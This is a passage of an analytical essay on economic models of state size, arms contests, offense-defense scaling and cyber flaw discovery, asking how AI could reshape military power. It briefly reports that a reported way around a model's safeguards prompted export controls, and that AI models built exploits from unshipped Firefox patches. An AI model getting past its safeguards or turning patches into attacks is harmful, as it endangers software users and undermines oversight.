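Alesina and Spolaore's full model lets the number of states adjust to how dangerous the world is. People meet at random in pairs and have resources to divide. Two people from the same country always split them evenly. Two people from different countries do the same unless a conflict breaks out, which happens with probability p, and then their countries' defence budgets determine the shares. If e is the amount at stake for each person, g the strength of people's dislike of a distant government and K the fixed cost of non-military government, majority votes lead to this number of equal states:

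N = √((g − pe)/2K)

More conflict means fewer and larger states, because a person in a large country meets fewer foreigners and defence costs less per head there. The table uses the invented values g = 1, e = 1 and K = 0.0125.

| Probability of conflict, p | Number of states | Share of all meetings that end in conflict | Defence spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 45% | 0.225 |
| 0.775 | 3 | 52% | 0.258 |
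| 0.6 | 4 | 45% | 0.225 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 8% | 0.042 |

When p falls from 0.9 to 0.775, two blocs become three countries, and both conflict and military spending rise. This happens because more meetings are now between foreigners, even though each such meeting is safer. Only a much larger fall in p makes the world more peaceful. Alesina and Spolaore used this to explain why the end of the cold war brought new states, local wars and disappointing savings on defence. In *War, Peace, and the Size of Countries* (2005), they found that clearer international property rights could also increase conflict, by making it safe for countries to break up.

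The price of weapons has no effect here either. Shares depend on the ratio of defence budgets, so if every country can buy twice as many drones for its money, arsenals double and nothing else changes. AI could affect the size of states only through one of the other variables. If it makes surprise attacks more tempting, p rises and the model predicts fewer, larger states. Automated policing might lower g by making discontent easier to contain, and a lower g would also produce larger states.

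I would not put much weight on the model's fit with the 1990s, since Alesina and Spolaore designed it with those events in mind. Ten years later, Spolaore still described systematic tests of such theories as future work. Alesina and Spolaore also list the lack of alliances as the first gap to fill. They suggest that each "country" in the model can be read as a bloc of allies, but this reading leaves out bargaining and free riding within the bloc.

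Spolaore also describes work in which trade and peace reinforce each other. Small countries can prosper through free trade and depend on it, so a peaceful, open world can sustain many of them. In a hostile world with high trade barriers, people want a large home market and a large army. In the model, both worlds are stable under the same technology and preferences. Governments that expect a world of closed blocs and prepare for one may therefore create it, so expectations about AI could matter as well as its costs.

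### Governments can grow when territory does not

A state can also respond to military competition by making its existing population more productive. In *Military Competition and Size and Composition of Economy and Government*, Teng (2012) models two states that divide their output between consumption and arms, and can invest in roads, schools and law courts to raise that output. Teng treats higher decisiveness, m, as greater economies of scale in warfare.

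A higher m raises the share of output spent on arms when rivals are evenly matched, but lowers it when one is much stronger. If states value victory and consumption equally in Teng's formula, two equal rivals each spend 20% of output on arms when m = 1 and 33% when m = 2. If one state has four times the military capability of the other, the same change in m lowers both states' share from about 14% to 10%. Equal rivals spend more because an advantage becomes more decisive. When the rivals are unequal, the weaker side's efforts become hopeless, so the stronger side can spend less too.

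As the army grows, so does the rest of the government. Equally matched rivals need a richer economy to pay for their forces, so they spend more on public services. If those services have diminishing returns, the civilian side of government can eventually grow faster than the military side. Teng uses this to explain Tilly's puzzle of why centuries of preparing for war left Europe with largely civilian states.

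Teng's historical cases include Song China, one of three rival powers in its region, which supported a huge army and intervened heavily in the economy to pay for it. The Ming, Mughal and Ottoman empires supposedly had little to fear and did little for their economies. That is a doubtful description of the Ottomans, who fought the Habsburgs, Persia and Russia for centuries. The cases also depend on the balance between rivals, which the model takes as given, so it cannot predict whether a new weapon will produce one empire or several competitors. Gunpowder produced large empires across Asia but competing national states in Europe, a difference Teng attributes to Europe's broken geography.

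If AI makes military advantages more decisive, we should expect the United States and China, which are fairly evenly matched, to spend more on arms and on the industries behind them. A much weaker country might reasonably spend less and look for a protector.

### What adjusts when borders stay put

These predictions may seem irrelevant because borders rarely move. If training costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year and made up all of F, the best size of a state would nearly double every year. Borders could not change that fast, and governments have mostly stopped enlarging their countries by conquest. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) attributes the sudden drop in territorial conquest after the Second World War to a norm against it. The American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq overthrew governments but left the borders unchanged.

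The norm against conquest has never stopped every attempt. According to *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), attempts to take whole countries became rare, but attempts to take part of one remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Attackers now tend to seize a small region and then try to avoid a war over it. In *Conquests Are Back* (2025), Fazal warns that the norm is crumbling, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the worst recent violation. But small seizures hardly change a country's population, so they do little to spread the fixed costs of defence over more people.

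In Alesina and Spolaore's model, no country conquers another, so the objection is less damaging to it than it looks. Borders change when voters agree to merge or split, or when a region leaves. Many countries have broken up since 1945, but voluntary mergers such as German reunification in 1990 have been rare. Borders can therefore adjust within a few years when the best size for a state falls, but mostly cannot when it rises, which leaves existing states too small for the technology they need.

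States in that position have the option of forming alliances. Alliances may also help explain why Orwell's forecast of a few giant states failed, since small countries could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection without becoming part of that ally's state. This is at most part of the explanation, because decolonisation had many other causes.

Governments are now considering something similar for AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some real choice over their technology. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) lists pooling money to build frontier models and hardware as one of several strategies under discussion. It argues that the right choice depends on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best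 systems and cheap alternatives. In the size model, a state facing a small premium can manage with a low F and has little reason to pool money, but if the premium is large, even an alliance may struggle to pay.

The other option is to depend on a larger state. Suppose F = 100 and a country of 5 people wants the system. Building its own would cost 20 per person. A country of 100 that already has the system could supply it for almost nothing, but it could charge nearly 20 per person and the small country would still do better than by building its own. The larger country could also demand obedience instead of money.

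A country that depends on another country's AI can lose access to it abruptly, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had put Mythos 5 and its sister model, Fable 5, under export controls covering every foreign country and every foreigner inside the United States. Anthropic said it had to cut off all its customers to comply. Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Washington lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

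An official told Axios that the worry was a reported way around the model's safeguards. The United States was not trying to coerce Britain, and no border moved, but Britain found that a foreign government could switch off a tool its institutions relied on. Winter-Levy and colleagues therefore advise middle powers to control something the frontier developers need, such as a critical part of the supply chain. In the example of the two countries, that would limit what the larger one could charge.

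If the best size for a state falls, we should expect some regions to secede. In Alesina and Spolaore's simulations, the largest country that no region wants to leave is smaller when conflict is less likely. Cheap access to force could have the same effect, since a region that can download an AI model and buy drones loses less protection by leaving. Spolaore's comparison also implies that when alliances become easier to form, unions with deep internal disagreements or little to fear from outside tend to break up.

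Such a region might not be able to leave peacefully. Spolaore finds that an external threat makes a region less eager to secede but also makes the central government more determined to keep it, so the struggle between them can use up more resources. In his model, the struggle is most intense when the two sides are about the same size. Cheap weapons could also intensify it if they let a small region fight like a large one, though the central government can buy the same weapons.

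## How much a larger arsenal is worth in a contest

If a region and the government it wants to leave can both buy cheap drones, the result depends on how much the government gains from having more of them. Contest success functions measure that gain. In the most common version, which Gordon Tullock popularised in work on lobbying, a side with x units of force against an opponent with y units has a chance of

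x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in force is. A side with twice its opponent's force wins 59% of the time if m = 0.5, 67% if m = 1 and 80% if m = 2. If m = 0, each side has an even chance regardless of its arms. As m grows without limit, the larger force's victory approaches certainty. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) treats m as a measure of noise, with luck mattering more when m is lower.

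In Spolaore's model of three populations, the same formula gave shares of land instead of chances of winning. The difference matters to a small state, which keeps a little of its territory with a 9% share but will probably lose everything with a 9% chance of winning.

### A side with almost nothing

In this ratio form, an unarmed side loses everything even to an opponent with a single rifle. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this unrealistic, because a victor has to spend money finding and extracting the spoils, and a nation that surrenders may keep some of them. He proposed a difference form, in which the chance depends on how many more units one side has:

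1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k does the work of m. With k = 0.02, an unarmed side that faces 100 units still has a 12% chance.

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, compares what the two forms imply for large armies, starting from the odds when two fighters meet one. Under the ratio form, 2,000 fighters have the same odds against 1,000. Under the difference form, 1,001 fighters have those odds against 1,000. The difference form therefore can't fit both a skirmish and a large battle unless k changes with the size of the armies.

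Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons never lose their effectiveness. He thought the difference form suited places with refuges and poor information, where the victor gets tired or distracted. By that standard, AI surveillance and machines that don't tire should bring combat closer to the ratio form, which would leave a side with almost no arms worse off. Mountains, cities and good camouflage bring it closer to the difference form.

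### Two budgets and one fixed cost

Take two invented budgets, 100 and 10. Since each side can buy (B − F)/c units, the ratio of their forces is

(100 − F) / (10 − F)

The marginal cost c cancels out, so a price cut that both sides share leaves their chances unchanged. The fixed cost does not cancel.

| Fixed cost F | Ratio of forces | Small side's chance, m = 0.5 | Small side's chance, m = 1 | Small side's chance, m = 2 |
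|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10:1 | 24.0% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 19:1 | 18.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 46:1 | 12.8% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 90:0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each increase in the fixed cost F hurts the small side more as F approaches that side's budget, because it takes a larger fraction of what remains. Low decisiveness protects the small side somewhat. With m = 0.5 and F = 8, the small side has 2 units left against 92, but it still does better than it would with m = 1 and no fixed cost.

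The table assumes both sides pay the same F, which is often wrong. Suppose the leader pays 8 to develop its own system, while the follower pays only 1 to adapt an open-weight model or a commercial drone. The leader then has 92 units and the follower has 9. The ratio is back to about 10:1, and with m = 1 the follower's chance of winning rises from 2.1% to 8.9%.

But the follower's units may be worse. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya give a version of the formula in which each side's force has its own weight. If older software makes each of the follower's units worth half of one of the leader's, the follower's chance of winning drops to 4.7%. That is still more than twice its chance if it paid 8 for the best system, which would leave it with 2 frontier units instead of 9 older ones. Paying for the frontier makes sense for the small side only if a frontier unit is worth more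 than 4.5 older ones. A small state with a budget far above F would give up a smaller share of its force by paying, so the better system could be worth buying for a much smaller advantage per unit.

The difference form reverses the result about costs. The large side's lead in units is

(100 − F)/c − (10 − F)/c = 90/c

Now the fixed cost F cancels, as long as both sides can pay it, and the cost per weapon c matters. With k = 0.02, the smaller side has a 14% chance of winning when c = 1 and a 2.7% chance when c = 0.5. Halving c hurts the smaller side because it doubles both arsenals, and so doubles the gap between them.

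That disagreement makes it harder to predict the effects of AI. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives a reason to prefer the ratio form. In difference forms, the odds change if one measures spending in cents instead of dollars. An analyst can correct for the units by rescaling k, but has no obvious way to choose k for a world in which every army has a hundred times as many drones.

Even so, cheap weapons can favour the large side without the difference form. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya also describe contests that can end in a draw, where a side's chance of winning is

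x^m / (z + x^m + y^m)

One can treat the constant z as the fixed strength of a third contestant, such as mountains or winter. If this contestant wins, neither army does. Let m = 1, F = 0 and z = 50, with the same two budgets.

| Marginal cost c | Large side wins | Draw | Small side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 31.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 87.0% | 4.3% | 8.7% |

For a small state that only wants to stay independent, a draw can count as a success. Its chance of holding out falls from about 38% to 13% when both sides have ten times as many weapons, because the winter that used to protect it is no longer enough. A fall in c for both sides is therefore neutral only if nothing else that affects the outcome has a fixed strength. The number of missiles needed to deter an attack would also be fixed, and in that case a lower price would help the small side.

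### When rivals choose what to spend

Governments can change their military budgets when prices change. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each chooses its arsenal to maximise its expected winnings minus its spending. When their arsenals are equal, one more unit raises a side's chance by m/(4x), which is worth mV/(4x). Each side keeps buying until that gain equals the unit's cost, c. This gives

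x = mV/(4c)

so each side spends cx = mV/4. Corchón derives this result for m no greater than 1.

Each side's equilibrium spending does not depend on the marginal cost of weapons, c. With V = 100 and m = 1, each side spends 25, which buys 25 units if c = 1 and 250 if c = 0.1. Each has an even chance of winning in both cases, so cheaper weapons lead both sides to buy more without saving money or gaining security. Waste increases with the number of rivals. In Corchón's formula, five equal rivals together spend 80 on a prize worth 100.

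Corchón's example has no fixed cost. Adding a fixed cost, F, of up to 25 raises each side's spending but doesn't change how many weapons it buys, because F doesn't affect what one more weapon costs or achieves. If F is above 25, arming costs each side more than it can expect to win from an equally armed rival, so they can't both keep competing.

The effect is very different when only one side's cost falls. Suppose new software cuts one rival's marginal cost to 0.25 while the other's stays at 1.

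| Situation | Units | Spending by each side | Chance of winning | Expected gain after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay c = 1 | 25 each | 25 | 50% each | 25 each |
| Leader pays 0.25, follower pays 1 | 64 and 16 | 16 | 80% and 20% | 64 and 4 |
| Both pay 0.25 | 100 each | 25 | 50% each | 25 each |

While the lead lasts, the leader's expected gain more than doubles and total military spending falls, because the follower has less reason to compete. Once the follower copies the software, both sides' spending and expected gains return to their original levels, but each side has four times as many weapons. In this example, the leader would pay up to 39 to prevent the copying, and the follower would pay up to 21 to achieve it. Export controls and espionage therefore look like part of the contest, but the formula for military spending leaves out their cost.

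The ratio form rules out a peace in which neither side arms, because a single rifle would then win the whole prize. The difference form allows such a peace. Hirshleifer gives an example with k = 0.04, a prize of V = 100 and a unit cost of c = 1. If neither side has arms, the first unit raises its buyer's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 1 and costs 1, so neither side gains by arming. If c were halved, the first unit would be worth twice its price, and either side would gain by buying it.

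Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, shows that when costs fall for both sides, peace can turn into a war in which each side varies its effort unpredictably to catch the other off guard. Ewerhart names armed drones as one technology that could have this effect, and finds it much harder to think of a conflict that ended peacefully because of better weapons.

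A fall in the weaker side's costs can also end its submission. Hirshleifer gives an example in which the stronger side values the prize at 400 and the weaker side values it at 100. The stronger side fields about 66 units, and the weaker side fields none and accepts a 6.7% chance of winning. Ewerhart's conditions imply that if the weaker side's marginal cost falls by about 27%, it stops submitting and becomes an insurgent that is usually inactive but occasionally attacks in force. This looks a little like the Sahel, except that the insurgents' attack in the example uses about 94 units against the government's 66. Rebels could outnumber the government that way at a single outpost, but hardly across a whole country.

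### How AI could change decisiveness

During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester described combat with two equations. If x units fight y units and each can fire at any enemy, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies firing at it:

dx/dt = −by and dy/dt = −ax

Here a and b are the effectiveness of a unit on each side. In these equations, ax² − by² stays constant throughout the battle, so a side's strength is the effectiveness of its units times the square of their number, which is Lanchester's square law. With equal weapons, 100 units that meet 50 destroy them and have 87 left. If an army of 100 catches another army of 100 split in half, it can destroy the halves one after the other and have 71 left.

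Quality is a poor substitute for numbers under this law. To win, an army with half as many units as its opponent needs units that are more than four times as effective. The small side in the budget example, with 2 units against 92, would need units more than 2,100 times as effective.

Lanchester's linear law covers opponents who cannot see each other well enough to concentrate their fire. Hidden units are harder to hit when there are fewer of them, so losses depend on the numbers on both sides:

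dx/dt = −bxy and dy/dt = −axy

Now 100 units that fight 50 end with only 50 left, and the smaller side can make up for its numbers with units just over twice as effective. Dividing an army no longer weakens it, which is one reason guerrillas can scatter.

Hirshleifer points out that Lanchester's equations contain no luck, so the stronger side always wins. The square law therefore behaves as if m were infinite rather than 2. Hwang adds that the equations approximate a random process, and do so well only when the forces are large and not closely matched, so chance can still decide a contest between near equals.

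AI could raise decisiveness by making large armies fight more as the square law describes. The law assumes that every unit can fire at the enemy and that none wastes fire on a target another has already destroyed. Human armies fall well short of that, partly because commanders cannot follow thousands of units at once. Software that divides targets among thousands of drones would let a larger force use more of its advantage. The smaller side can buy the same software but would gain less from it, because its few units are easier to coordinate without it.

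Faster decisions have a less certain effect. They leave a losing army less time to retreat or call for help, which favours the larger force. But if a surprise attack can destroy most of an arsenal within minutes, the side that strikes first may win even with a smaller arsenal.

If contests do become highly decisive, many countries may stop competing. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) analyses difference-form contests among many rivals when luck matters little. Each rival either is willing to spend nearly as much as the prize is worth to the second most motivated rival, or spends nothing. Rivals who value the prize less than the top two do always drop out. Applied to states, this would mean a few heavily armed powers and many that barely arm, even without a fixed cost of entry.

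Dispersal and hiding lower decisiveness by moving combat towards the linear law. Decoys also help the side that uses them. If a small army sets out nine decoys for every real vehicle and the enemy cannot tell them apart, nine-tenths of the enemy's fire is wasted, and under the square law the small army can beat a force up to 3.2 times its size. If better image recognition lets the enemy ignore eight of the nine decoys, that figure drops to 1.4. AI helps both to hide forces and to find them, and whether hiding or finding improves faster may differ between a desert and a city.

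Shared software could make luck more important in another way. An army of 10,000 soldiers contains good and bad shots, and their errors largely average out. If 10,000 drones run the same program, one flaw can disable them all at once. If the chance of such a failure is 5% and the force can't win without its drones, adding more of them can't raise its chance of winning above 95%. The smaller side then keeps some chance of winning however badly outnumbered it is, much as it does in the difference form. A large force can reduce this risk by using several different programs, but it then has to pay for each one.

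### What battle records show

Few estimates of m exist, and they differ widely. Hwang estimated it at 0.70 from 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and at 3.42 from 188 engagements in the Second World War. A side outnumbered two to one has a 38% chance of winning under the lower estimate and a 9% chance under the higher one. At ten to one, those chances fall to 17% and about 0.04%. A forecaster would therefore advise a small state to keep fighting under the lower estimate but to find an ally under the higher one.

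The two estimates use different measures, which may explain some of the gap between them, although war may well have become more decisive between those periods too. The earlier estimate uses numbers of soldiers, while the later one uses "combat power", a score that military historians assembled for each side. Headcounts ignore quality, which probably makes superior force look less valuable than it was. Scores assigned after a battle may make it look more valuable, because the people assigning them know who won. Jia and Skaperdas discuss this hindsight problem but also cite evidence that it is not severe.

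The records also contain few very unequal battles, because a commander who expects to lose badly will usually retreat. Jia and Skaperdas add that armies change how much they commit as a battle unfolds. A side that is clearly winning may hold back its reserves, and so appear to win with less force than it would have needed against stiffer resistance.

The same records suggest that m leaves out much of what wins battles. Jia and Skaperdas summarise work by Rotte and Schmidt on battles since 1600, which found that adding one attacker per defender raised the attacker's chance of success by about 5 percentage points. Better leadership raised it by 45 points, better morale by 27 and better intelligence by 26, while a technological advantage had no detectable effect. Here too, historians rated these qualities after the battles, so the figure for leadership in particular may be too high. But if the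 estimates are roughly right, AI could matter more by improving intelligence and command than by making each weapon cheaper.

Hwang also tested which formula fits the seventeenth-century battles better, using a general form that equals the difference form when one parameter is 0 and approaches the ratio form as that parameter nears 1. The estimate was 1.13, which favours the ratio form and its result that a shared fall in c changes nothing. But the estimate comes from a single set of battles, fought with muskets and pikes, and Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya warn that researchers in other fields have needed unrealistic amounts of data to tell similar formulas apart.

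Massoni, Mildenberger and Pietri (2016) studied the space game *EVE Online* because good data were scarce. The game's developer gave them records of nearly everything that 390,000 players did in January 2011. These records avoid many of the gaps in military archives, but the players risked only virtual ships and time, so the game is a doubtful guide to how frightened soldiers fight. It may be a better guide to battles between machines.

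## When a small force is enough to deter or deny

The contest formulas compare one arsenal with another, as though each side wanted to beat the other, but many small polities want only to be left alone. For that, it can be enough to sink so many landing craft that an invasion fails (denial), or to threaten so much damage that an invasion would not be worth it (deterrence). These are absolute aims that take a certain amount of force, whereas the relative aim of beating a rival takes more force than the rival has.

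Suppose an absolute aim takes T units. A small polity with budget B is viable, in the sense that it can afford to achieve the aim, if

B ≥ F + cT

Here are three invented cases with a budget of 10 and a need for 1,000 units.

| Fixed cost F | Marginal cost c | Total cost | Viable with a budget of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 12 | No |
| 2 | 0.005 | 7 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.005 | 11 | No |

Halving the price of a unit makes the small polity viable, which it could not do when only the ratio of the two arsenals mattered. Also tripling the fixed cost makes the polity unviable again. Cheap drones would therefore make this polity viable unless they work only with a system it can't afford.

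The need T can also change. If T is the amount of damage that makes an attacker give up, it depends on what the attacker minds losing, and a government that sends machines instead of soldiers may tolerate far heavier losses. If T doubles to 2,000 when c halves, the total cost is 12 again.

### When the attacker's arsenal sets the need

A state that has to match an attacker's weapons one for one must spend as much as the attacker, whatever the weapons cost. Suppose instead that one defending unit offsets d attacking units. Against an attacker with budget B₁ who pays the same prices, the defender must spend

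F + (B₁ − F)/d

The marginal cost c cancels out here too. With F = 2, the small polity must spend 11.8 against a budget of 100 if d = 10, which exceeds its own budget of 10. If d = 20, it needs only 6.9. The break-even point is d = 12.25. Raising F to 6 moves that point to 23.5, because the small polity then has only 4 left for units.

These are large advantages. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) cites the rule of thumb that an invading army has to be three times as large as the defending one. With d = 3, the small polity would have to spend about 35. It could hold out with its budget of 10 only if the attacker needed about three-quarters of its money for other purposes. Large states do have other borders and enemies, which may protect some small neighbours better than their own weapons do.

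A price cut that only the defender gets has a different effect. If AI halves the price of interceptors and leaves the price of bombers unchanged, the result is the same as doubling d.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, since a few weapons are then enough to deter. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and small. They do worst in between, where deterrence takes heavy spending and wars still happen. A technology that shifted the advantage only partway from attack to defence could therefore leave states worse off.

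### First attack, then defence

In these examples, d stays the same however large the armies grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that d usually changes as armies grow. They examine how an attacker's prospects change when both sides' forces grow in the same proportion, as they might if AI and robotics made weapons cheaper for everyone. In their models, this growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

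The invasion model divides a front into points. The defender cannot tell where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker concentrates on as few points as possible, but too many vehicles at one point get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery. To break through at a point, the attacker has to destroy all the defenders there, who have the advantage of cover.

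Garfinkel and Dafoe plot an example with ten points, each with room for at most one unit of force, in which the attacker loses two units for every defending unit it destroys. If each side has one unit, the defender has 0.1 units at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With three units each, the attacker sends one unit to each of three points, loses 0.6 at each and gets a total of 1.2 through. With five units each, the defender has 0.5 units at every point, which is enough to use up the one unit the attacker can send there, so nothing gets through.

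Their model of cyberattacks is similar. A system contains a fixed number of unknown flaws, and each side finds them at random, one per unit of effort. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it too, so the expected number of useful flaws is the number the attacker finds times the share the defender has missed. Their formulas give these results for a system with ten flaws.

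| Force or effort on each side | Force that breaks through | Usable flaws for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At low levels the defence is full of gaps, and a bigger attacker can exploit more of them. Eventually the defender covers everything.

The attacker's early gains appear only in the total force that breaks through. As a share of the attacking army, that force falls from 80% with one unit each to 40% with three. An attacker who needs a certain number of tanks behind the lines, or a single way into a power station's computers, cares about the total, so absolute aims matter for attackers too.

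The invasion formula also implies that a defender with half a unit at each of the ten points can stop an army of any size, because no attacker can fit more than one unit at a point. Geography therefore sets the threshold T at five units, and a state with a front half as long needs half as many. If this were realistic, cheap force could protect a compact state from a neighbour with a hundred times its budget.

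But the model has only one round of fighting. In the example, the first wave would destroy the defenders at a point, and a second wave could then drive through unopposed. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the basic pattern to hold over several rounds, though they had not explored this in depth. Even if it does, the defenders would probably lose their protection against arbitrarily large armies.

They have some support for the pattern on land. They cite a much more detailed 1991 model of ground combat, with several dozen parameters, in which larger forces also help the attacker first and the defender later. They also discuss the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. France did not extend the line along the Belgian border, apparently in large part because of the cost, and Germany's plan of attack exploited the gap. They think the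 defence might well have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. A full defence at any one point must stop nearly every attack there. A defender who spends enough must be able to provide a full defence everywhere. At some lower level of spending, the defence must have gaps worth attacking. And the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, but achieve something if it succeeds at even one.

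### Software flaws that keep arriving

The Firefox web browser has become a test of the model of software flaws. Its maker, Mozilla, reports in *The zero-days are numbered* that one release in April 2026 fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding one flaw, while defenders lacked the resources to find them all. It now expects defenders to find them all, since "the defects are finite". This expectation matches the second half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which the defender runs out of gaps to close.

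The Firefox team had not reached that point by November. After the April fixes, another company, OpenAI, said its model had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Mozilla had also warned in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, which might create new flaws as fast as AI finds old ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model assumes that no new flaws appear, and they expect a decisive advantage for defence only if flaws are found faster than new ones appear.

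In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless once the defender finds it, but in practice someone still has to repair it and get the repair to users. Firefox's engineers now spend 27% of their effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). A published repair can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, for about $1,000 each. Google has discovered an AI tool designed to turn security patches into attacks (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). Firefox has released updates on a faster schedule since September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026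 Q3*). The security expert Bruce Schneier agrees that AI flaw-finding favours defenders, but only if they can repair flaws and deliver the repairs quickly (Schneier, 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*).

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models these delays as a queue. Flaws keep appearing, and each waits for a defender to find it and then for a repair, while the attackers exploiting it attract others. In the paper's starting example, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, defenders find flaws at a rate of 0.25, and the effective rate of repair is 0.20. Although both defensive steps are faster than the growth in attackers, the average flaw suffers 34 attacks before it is repaired.

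They then double the AI capabilities of both sides. The rate at which attackers recruit others rises from 0.40 to 0.80, but the rate at which they leave stays at 0.25, so their number grows at a rate of 0.55. Repair becomes much faster, but the rate at which defenders discover flaws only doubles, to 0.50. Attackers now multiply faster than defenders find flaws, and the expected number of attacks on a flaw becomes infinite. This happens because the model lets attackers multiply without limit, and the number is finite in a second version where attackers lose interest over time. The first version still shows that an equal improvement on both sides can hurt the defender, by moving the bottleneck from repair to discovery.

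The result depends on what AI speeds up. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attack, defence and the arrival of new flaws all speeding up in the same proportion, and the typical number of open flaws stays the same.

A small polity gets repairs to common software without paying for them, but it has to protect its tax system and power grid itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that defenders have difficulty using AI tools in critical sectors because there are no standard quality checks for them, while attackers face no such constraint.

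A small polity might instead try to deter a large one by threatening cyberattacks. Lohn notes that these are cheap to start and that an advanced country has many digital targets, but physical damage is much harder to cause than a data breach. The Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) discusses Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Much of the expense was the espionage needed to learn how the plant worked, and a country that wanted to threaten ten plants might have to pay most of that cost ten times. Its weapons could also stop working without warning, since a software release like Firefox's in April might fix every flaw it had been saving.

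### Missiles and drone swarms

Missile defence may never reach the stage at which growth helps the defender. In a formula that Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the literature on combat modelling, the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles. If A is the number of missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor stops its missile and Q the chance that a missile hits the target if nothing stops it, the expected number of hits is

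Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose every missile faces two interceptors, each with a 70% chance of stopping it, and every missile that gets past them hits. About 9% of the missiles then hit, however many are fired. Ten missiles produce 0.9 hits on average, and a thousand produce 90. The defender could keep hits from rising with the number of missiles only by filling the sky with interceptors so densely that no path to the target remained open. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because the interceptors would interfere with one another and might collide.

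This puts a small state at a disadvantage when it has to protect its capital from a neighbour's missiles, but helps it when it wants to sink an invasion fleet with its own. One hit may be enough to stop a ship, so the number of missiles that hit matters more than the percentage.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also consider a swarm of attacking drones that meets a swarm of defending ones. Defending drones can hover over an area and coordinate their movements, and each can take on several attackers in turn, so blocking every path is more plausible than with missiles. They expect growing swarms to help attackers at first, and think it plausible "but far from certain" that still larger ones would help defenders. This applies only if drones are the main defence against drones, because guns and other weapons could change the result.

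### Small nuclear arsenals

Nuclear weapons have a very high fixed cost and steeply diminishing returns. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* uses small arsenals as a partial illustration of a technology on which ten times the spending does not bring ten times the benefit. In the viability condition, F is very large and T is small, so the price of an additional warhead hardly matters. A state gets no protection from nuclear weapons unless it can pay for the programme, but once it has done so, a few weapons may be enough to deter a far larger opponent.

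The diminishing returns depend on the chance that a weapon survives an attack and reaches its target. If each weapon has the same chance s, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n weapons arrives is

1 − (1 − s)^n

| Chance for each weapon | At least one of 10 arrives | At least one of 100 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |

Adding 90 weapons makes little difference in the first row but a large one in the second, which represents a world with much better surveillance or missile defence. In that world, a state with ten weapons would have to build about a hundred more to get back to 89%, so the diminishing returns to nuclear weapons are not permanent.

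A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how this affects the temptation to strike first. If I is the cost of the attack, L the loss from retaliation and π the chance of destroying or stopping the whole arsenal, a first strike pays only if the gain exceeds

(I + (1 − π)L)/π

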